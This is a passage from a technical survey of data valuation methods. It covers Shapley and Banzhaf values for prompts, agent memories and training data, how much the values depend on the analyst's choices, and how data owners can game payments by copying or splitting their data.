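The filter is a good way to shorten a prompt, but it did not improve the answers. A second test on HotpotQA, graded by a language model, seems to contradict this, since GPT-5.4 and three other models all scored higher with the filtered text. That test is hard to trust because GPT-5.4 scored only 58.9% with the full text, far below its exact-match score on the same dataset, and a grader should accept an answer that matches exactly. On CL-Bench, a test of learning from long documents, filtering lowered the pass rate for four of five models and raised GPT-5.4's by a quarter of a percentage point.

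Strong models may still benefit from dropping low-valued documents, despite these results. Chen and colleagues always removed half of the text, including useful sentences when there were many, while Deng and colleagues' rule removes only passages valued at zero or less. Testing that rule on a recent model would separate the effect of the model from the effect of the cut-off.

### Valuing memories from past use

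An agent must decide which memories to store before it knows what questions it will be asked. *MemLens* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates each memory's Shapley value on a related past question. It samples 20 to 100 subsets of memories and measures how much each subset improves a small model's answer, as graded by another model. It stores only memories above a chosen value and ranks them by value when retrieving them. Wei and colleagues report a better balance of answer quality, speed and prompt length on simulated conversations with a student. They did not compare Shapley values with leave-one-out. The method also assumes that a memory's value carries over to new questions, although they note that a memory useful for one question may be irrelevant to another.

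*Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (Behnam, 2026) proves that the records agents already keep of which memories they retrieved and whether they succeeded are usually not enough to determine each memory's value. Suppose an agent always retrieves two memories and succeeds 70% of the time, whichever two they are. It might succeed 50% of the time with no memories, with each memory adding 10 percentage points, or 90% of the time with no memories, with each one subtracting 10. Both explanations fit every episode, so more episodes with two memories can't show which is right.

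A record of this kind can still reveal differences in value between memories, for the same reason that the scores for in-context examples in fixed-length prompts always add up to zero. It can therefore be used to rank memories, but not to decide which ones to keep by whether they score above zero. Even the differences can't be determined when each question has its own memories and occurs only once, or when two memories always appear together. Behnam checked 14 standard memory benchmarks in 55 configurations, and none of them determined the value of even one memory.

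The remedy is to change what the agent retrieves. Behnam's method shares one store of memories across questions, varies the number retrieved, and fills part of each set with relevant memories that the agent has seldom used. On HotpotQA, the share of memories whose values the record could determine rose from 0.1% to 79.7%. Varying the number alone was not enough, because the top three memories for a question are always among its top five. These percentages assume that memories don't interact, and a value that the record determines may still be imprecise.

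Retrieving seldom-used memories to collect better evidence can make the answers worse in the meantime. On HotpotQA, accuracy fell by 2.6 points because these memories sometimes displaced the ones that held the answer. But on LoCoMo, a set of long conversations where ordinary retrieval found only 24% of the relevant memories, accuracy rose by 2.7 points.

Another option is a small planned experiment, such as the one in *MemTrial* (2026), which studies agents that manage investment portfolios. It estimates the effects of four factors from eight runs instead of all 16 combinations. These runs can't separate each factor's effect from the joint effect of the other three, but the estimate equals the factor's Banzhaf value if that joint effect is negligible.

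## How far do the values depend on choices made by whoever computes them?

Anyone who computes data values has to choose a performance metric, a validation set, a learning algorithm, the weights on subset sizes, and the group of items to value together. In the three-item example, changing only the weights could reverse the order of A and C. The other choices can also reorder the items.

Suppose three owners hold A, B and C and divide $1,200 by Shapley value, with utility originally defined as the share of validation examples that the model gets right. The analyst could instead use the square or square root of that share, which would rank models in the same order. The analyst could also give zero utility to any subset with only one item, reasoning that nobody would train a model on so little.

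| Utility | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share correct | $400 | $400 | $400 |
| Share correct, squared | $356 | $356 | $489 |
| Square root of share correct | $411 | $411 | $378 |
| Share correct, single items count as zero | $333 | $333 | $533 |

The payments in every row satisfy the Shapley axioms for that row's utility. C's payment ranges from $378 to $533, although the model trained on all three items is the same in each row.

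### Equally defensible utilities

Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, measured how much such choices matter on three classification and two regression tasks. They varied one choice at a time:

- **Small subsets.** An ordinary regression with 100 input variables has no unique solution for fewer than 100 records, so somebody must decide what a subset of 80 records is worth. The OpenDataVal software ignores subsets of fewer than five by default. Diehl and Wilson gave every subset below a cut-off the utility of an untrained model, and moved the cut-off between zero and 10% of the dataset.
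- **The scale of the score.** For regression, they compared mean squared error with its square root.
- **The cost of errors.** For classification, they let a false alarm cost between 1 and 1.5 times as much as a correct detection is worth.

On a credit dataset, moving the cut-off for small subsets changed the median item's payment by about 5 times the average payment, and some payments by up to 15 times the average. Shifts this large are possible because many values are negative and partly cancel in the total. Sampling error may account for some of the movement, since noise tends to widen the gap between the highest and lowest of many estimates.

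The rankings also changed. If a developer dropped the lowest-valued 10% of items, the choice of utility would determine whether 2 to 5% of all items were kept or dropped. The cut-off for small subsets hardly affected Banzhaf rankings, because the Banzhaf value gives those subsets almost no weight, but the other two choices affected Banzhaf and Shapley rankings about equally. Leave-one-out values don't depend on small subsets, and rescaling the score can't change their order.

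A dishonest analyst can search for a utility that gives the values they want with little extra computation, because most of the work is in training the models, and the same models can be rescored under every candidate utility. When the utility depends on error costs, a group's total value changes linearly with the cost ratio, so the ratio that favours the group most is at one end of the allowed range. An honest analyst can use the same search to measure how sensitive the values are to the choice of utility.

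### A geometric picture of the metric

Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-Based Data Valuation*, valued the same 100 training points under two common metrics for yes-or-no classification, accuracy and F1. They used the same trained models, test points and random orders, so only the metric could change the points' ranking. The table shows Kendall's correlation between the two rankings.

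| Dataset | Shapley | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|
| Breast | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Wind | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Pol | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Heart | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| CPU | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| 2DPlanes | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Titanic | −0.19 | 0.94 |
| Credit | −0.47 | 0.87 |

On Breast the choice hardly matters. On Credit, the two Shapley rankings disagree about nearly three quarters of all pairs of items.

The paper explains these differences geometrically. Most metrics for yes-or-no classification depend on two quantities: the share of test examples that the model correctly labels positive, and the share that it labels positive at all. Each training item has a Shapley value for each quantity, and these two values are its coordinates on a plane. Each metric corresponds to a direction on that plane, and an item's value under that metric is how far its point lies along that direction.

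The choice of performance metric can reverse the ranking of two items. Suppose item X raises correct positives by 2 percentage points and all positive predictions by 3, while item Y raises correct positives by 1 point and doesn't change the number of positive predictions. Accuracy equals twice the correct positives minus all positive predictions, plus a constant, so X is worth 1 point and Y is worth 2. F1 depends, to a first approximation, only on correct positives, so X is worth more than Y under F1.

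If all the points lie on one line, every pair swaps at the same direction, so the ranking holds over the widest possible range of directions. If the points are scattered, even a small turn swaps some pairs. Tamine and colleagues measure robustness as the average turn needed to swap a given number of pairs, divided by the largest possible average, 45 degrees. With 100 items there are 4,950 pairs. On Titanic, a turn of about 3 degrees swapped 500 pairs in the Shapley ranking, compared with about 20 degrees for Banzhaf. On Credit, it took about 4 degrees for Shapley and 37 for Banzhaf.

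Banzhaf rankings are more robust because their points lie close to a single line. On Titanic, an item's effects on the two quantities agree most in medium-sized subsets, where most of the Banzhaf value's weight falls. But this robustness doesn't extend to log loss, which scores the model's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no answers. The correlation between Banzhaf rankings by accuracy and by log loss was never above 0.38 on the eight datasets.

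Some of the published figures must be wrong, however. For Shapley values on Credit, the paper reports correlations of −0.47 between accuracy and F1, −0.59 between accuracy and log loss, and −0.43 between F1 and log loss, which add up to −1.49. Ties aside, at least two of the three metrics must rank any two items in the same order, so three correlations of this kind can't add up to less than −1. The overall pattern is more trustworthy than any single figure, and Credit's −0.47 may be one of the errors.

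The choice of metric doesn't always matter. On two of three regression datasets, all three semivalues tested had a robustness score of 0.99 out of 1 for mixtures of squared and absolute error.

Changing the learning algorithm had a smaller effect. When the same paper replaced logistic regression with a small neural network and kept accuracy as the metric, the rank correlation between the two sets of Shapley values was between 0.62 and 0.82 on four datasets. Part of that disagreement comes from randomness in training the network.

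### The make-up of the validation set

In the three-item example, C's value equals the share of validation examples that come from the third source, and A and B split the rest equally. If that share is a third, each owner gets $400, but if it is half, C's owner gets $600 and the other two get $300 each. Whoever assembles the validation set therefore decides how much C's owner is paid.

In *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts*, Shen, Yang and Liu (2026) added random noise to the features of the validation points, as a company might do to protect privacy, and recomputed Shapley values with a nearest-neighbour formula. The noise shifted the values systematically, lowering their average, moving them closer to zero and leaving fewer of them positive.

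Noise moves a validation point, so its nearest neighbours change. Near the boundary between two classes, the new neighbours have mixed labels, and the positive and negative contributions to each training point's value cancel out. Far from the boundary, the prediction stays the same, but credit is distributed differently and fewer training points get a positive value. The drop in the average also follows from the efficiency axiom, because the values must add up to less if noise makes the classifier less accurate on the validation set.

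Shen and colleagues propose a correction. It divides the validation points into those near a boundary and those far from one, stretches the scores from each group back to their original spread, and then shifts all the scores until the original fraction is positive. On six real datasets, the corrected values closely matched the clean ones in spread and in the number of positive values. This is weak evidence for the method, because the correction uses the clean values to set those two quantities. In this form, it can only be applied by someone who already has the clean values and so doesn't need it.

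### Which other items are present

A seller may compute a high value for a record using their own dataset, while a buyer who already has a similar record would gain almost nothing from it. *A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation* proposes *Distributional Shapley*, which removes this dependence on one particular dataset. The method draws many random sets of m − 1 items from a population, adds the item being valued to each, and averages that item's Data Shapley values across the resulting datasets of size m. The result equals the item's average marginal contribution to a random sample whose size is equally likely to be any number from 0 to m − 1.

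In the three-item example, suppose copies of A make up half of the population. For datasets of three items, A's value is then 2/3 times the average of 1, 1/2 and 1/4, or about 0.39. If copies of A make up only a tenth of the population, its value rises to 0.60.

The paper proves that, if small changes to the training data have only a small effect on the utility, similar items have similar distributional values and an item has similar values in similar populations. The first result also saves computation, because a program can value a random sample of the items and predict the rest. This shortcut, combined with sampling small subsets more often, made the calculation 500 times faster on 50,000 images.

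The paper then tested whether distributional values could serve as list prices. A broker valued a set of points without seeing the buyers' data. Each buyer already held 100 or 500 points and valued the same set after adding it to their own data. The broker and the buyers generally ranked the points similarly, and they agreed closely on the value of the whole set even when the rank correlation was only about 0.6. On a dataset about diabetes patients, adding points in the broker's order improved the model about as much as adding them in the buyer's order. However, the broker and the buyers drew their data from the same population and used the same task, algorithm and metric. The paper names the last three restrictions as its main remaining limitation.

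When many owners contribute data, the population matters even for ordinary Shapley values. Under the c/k rule from *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, described earlier, a dataset adds roughly c/k to a pool of k others of similar size. Averaged over all pool sizes, and adjusted for the dataset's own size, this means that an owner's Shapley value approaches

(owner's number of records / average number) × c × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(I − 1)) / I

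where I is the number of owners, and c compares the owner's data with the population that the other owners come from. The error is of order 1/I. With 1,000 owners, a dataset of average size and a c of 5 percentage points, the formula gives about 0.037 points. Doubling the number of owners reduces this to about 0.020.

The size-weighted average of c over the population is zero, so an owner whose data resembles everyone else's has a c near zero and receives only a small remainder. The same owner can have a positive c in one population and a negative c in another. For example, a hospital with mostly elderly patients may add a lot to a group of children's hospitals and nothing to a group of hospitals like itself.

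This dependence on other people's data also causes the privacy problem mentioned earlier. If A's owner knows that the record is worth 2/3 when nobody else has it, and receives only 1/3, the owner can infer that exactly one other person submitted a copy. For a medical record, that may be sensitive. *Threshold KNN-Shapley* exploits this kind of leak in an attack that uses nearest-neighbour Shapley values to detect whether a particular person's record is in the dataset. The attack is only a proof of concept, so it shows that values can leak information but not how much they usually leak.

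### Copying and splitting

Paying owners according to these values gives them a reason to change which items are present. A publisher can earn more by posting the same text on a second site, and an owner of training data can earn more by submitting a copy from a second account. Suppose two owners hold the same fact, worth 1 to the model. If one also submits a copy, that owner's total Shapley value rises from 1/2 to 2/3 and the other's falls to 1/3. With ten accounts, the copier would get 10/11.

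Three identical copies have Banzhaf values of only 1/4 each, so the copier's total stays at 1/2 while the honest owner's value drops from 1/2 to 1/4. The copier now has two thirds of the total value. Copying gains the copier nothing if the buyer pays raw Banzhaf values, but if the buyer scales the payments to a fixed budget, it gains the copier as much in this example as under the Shapley value.

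*Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (Han, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2020) proves general versions of these results. It assumes diminishing returns and that a copy adds nothing once another copy is present. Under these assumptions, the copier's total Shapley value never falls as copies are added. The total Banzhaf value stays the same after one extra copy and never rises after more. In the paper's example of diminishing returns, an owner's data adds 3 to an empty set, 2 on average when one other owner is present, and 1 when two are.

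| Copies the owner submits | Total Shapley value | Total Banzhaf value | Total leave-one-out value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.33 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

Copying data raises its total Shapley value because only the first copy in a random ordering adds any value, and the first of several copies tends to come earlier than a single item would. Earlier items add more when returns diminish. As the number of copies grows, the total approaches 3, the value of the data on its own.

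Owners can also gain by splitting data without copying any of it. In *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) consider two owners whose data is useful only in combination, so each gets 1/2. If one owner splits their data between two accounts, and the model needs all three parts, each account gets 1/3 and that owner gets 2/3. So no rule can assign exact Shapley values to accounts and also prevent owners from gaining by opening more accounts.

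They then simulated eight owners with 60 examples each. The table shows an owner's total payment after cheating, as a multiple of what the owner would receive without cheating.

| Rule | Split across three accounts | Copy and split |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley, by account | 1.60 | 1.74 |
| Raw Banzhaf, by account | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| Shapley, near-duplicates grouped by similarity | 1.61 | 0.96 |
| Shapley, true owners known | 1.00 | 0.96 |

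The Banzhaf figures come from raw values. Burnat and Davidson did not test scaled payments, but they warn that scaling the values to a fixed budget can turn a loss from cheating into a gain.

One defence groups near-duplicate items, trains on one representative of each group, and computes the values of the groups. This stopped copying but not splitting, because the parts of a split dataset don't resemble each other. Preventing splits requires knowing who owns which account, for example through identity checks, and a fee for each account would limit how many are worth opening. If the similarity threshold is too loose, the program merges data from different honest owners, which in one test raised the gain from splitting to 1.84, higher than with no defence. On a set of news texts, the defence against near-duplicates worked at thresholds of 0.90 or below and failed at 0.95, while on a set of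 photographs it worked at 0.90 and above.

*Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025) defines an owner's value as the sum of the Data Shapley values of the owner's individual records. This protects against splitting, because moving a fixed set of records between accounts can't change the sum. Adding copies of the records can still change it.

In federated learning, clients keep their data and train on it themselves, so they can cheat in another way. *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation in Federated Learning* (2025) describes clients who substitute different data when the organiser retrains on subsets to compute the values. The main model is already finished by then, so a client can raise its value without improving its contribution to that model.

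### Using the values as payment

Shapley payments are arguably not arbitrary, because the axioms hold for any stated utility and the parties only have to agree on one. They can specify the metric, validation set, training method and treatment of small subsets in a contract before anyone computes a value.

The objection is that the axioms don't help the parties choose a utility. In the $1,200 example, C's owner would argue that single items should count as zero, and the owners of A and B would prefer the square root. Diehl and Wilson conclude that the fairness of the payments depends on whether the people involved agree on the utility, and suggest consensus procedures or regulatory standards to limit the options.

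A contract that fixes the utility function in advance prevents an analyst from searching for one that favours a friend. This works best where the utility is money. If a buyer can estimate the profit from each model, nobody can justify squaring it, because the buyer is dividing the profit itself. The estimate is still uncertain, because it depends on what each kind of error costs and on what the buyer would have done with a model trained on very little data. A contract also does not stop owners from copying their data or splitting it across several identities, so a buyer who pays by Shapley value needs to detect duplicates and verify identities.

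A buyer must also decide what to pay people whose data turns out to be worth almost nothing. Mesana, Caporossi and Gambs (2025), in *Measuring the Hidden Cost of Data Valuation through Collective Disclosure*, point out that a buyer has to collect everyone's data before finding out whose is valuable. They simulated a buyer who wanted to predict which Yelp reviews are helpful, and a "data union" that released its members' reviews only in noisy form. The buyer could reach the target accuracy with the best 10% of the reviews, but only after obtaining repeated noisy copies of all of them to estimate their values. With randomly chosen reviews, the buyer needed nearly the whole set.

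Mesana and colleagues therefore argue for a minimum payment to every member. This breaks the null item axiom, which gives nothing to an item that adds nothing, so the payment has to come from a separate budget. The argument seems sound as long as the buyer needs all the data for the valuation. A broker who lists distributional values in advance could avoid part of this cost, because buyers could choose records before receiving them. The broker would still have to collect a large sample.

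Before paying anyone, an analyst can recompute the values under each metric that the parties consider reasonable. This only requires rescoring the models already trained, whereas testing another learning algorithm requires training new ones. An owner whose payment barely changes across metrics has little reason to dispute it. If payments differ widely, the parties can average the metrics. Because the values are linear in the metric, this also averages the payments if each metric assigns the same total.
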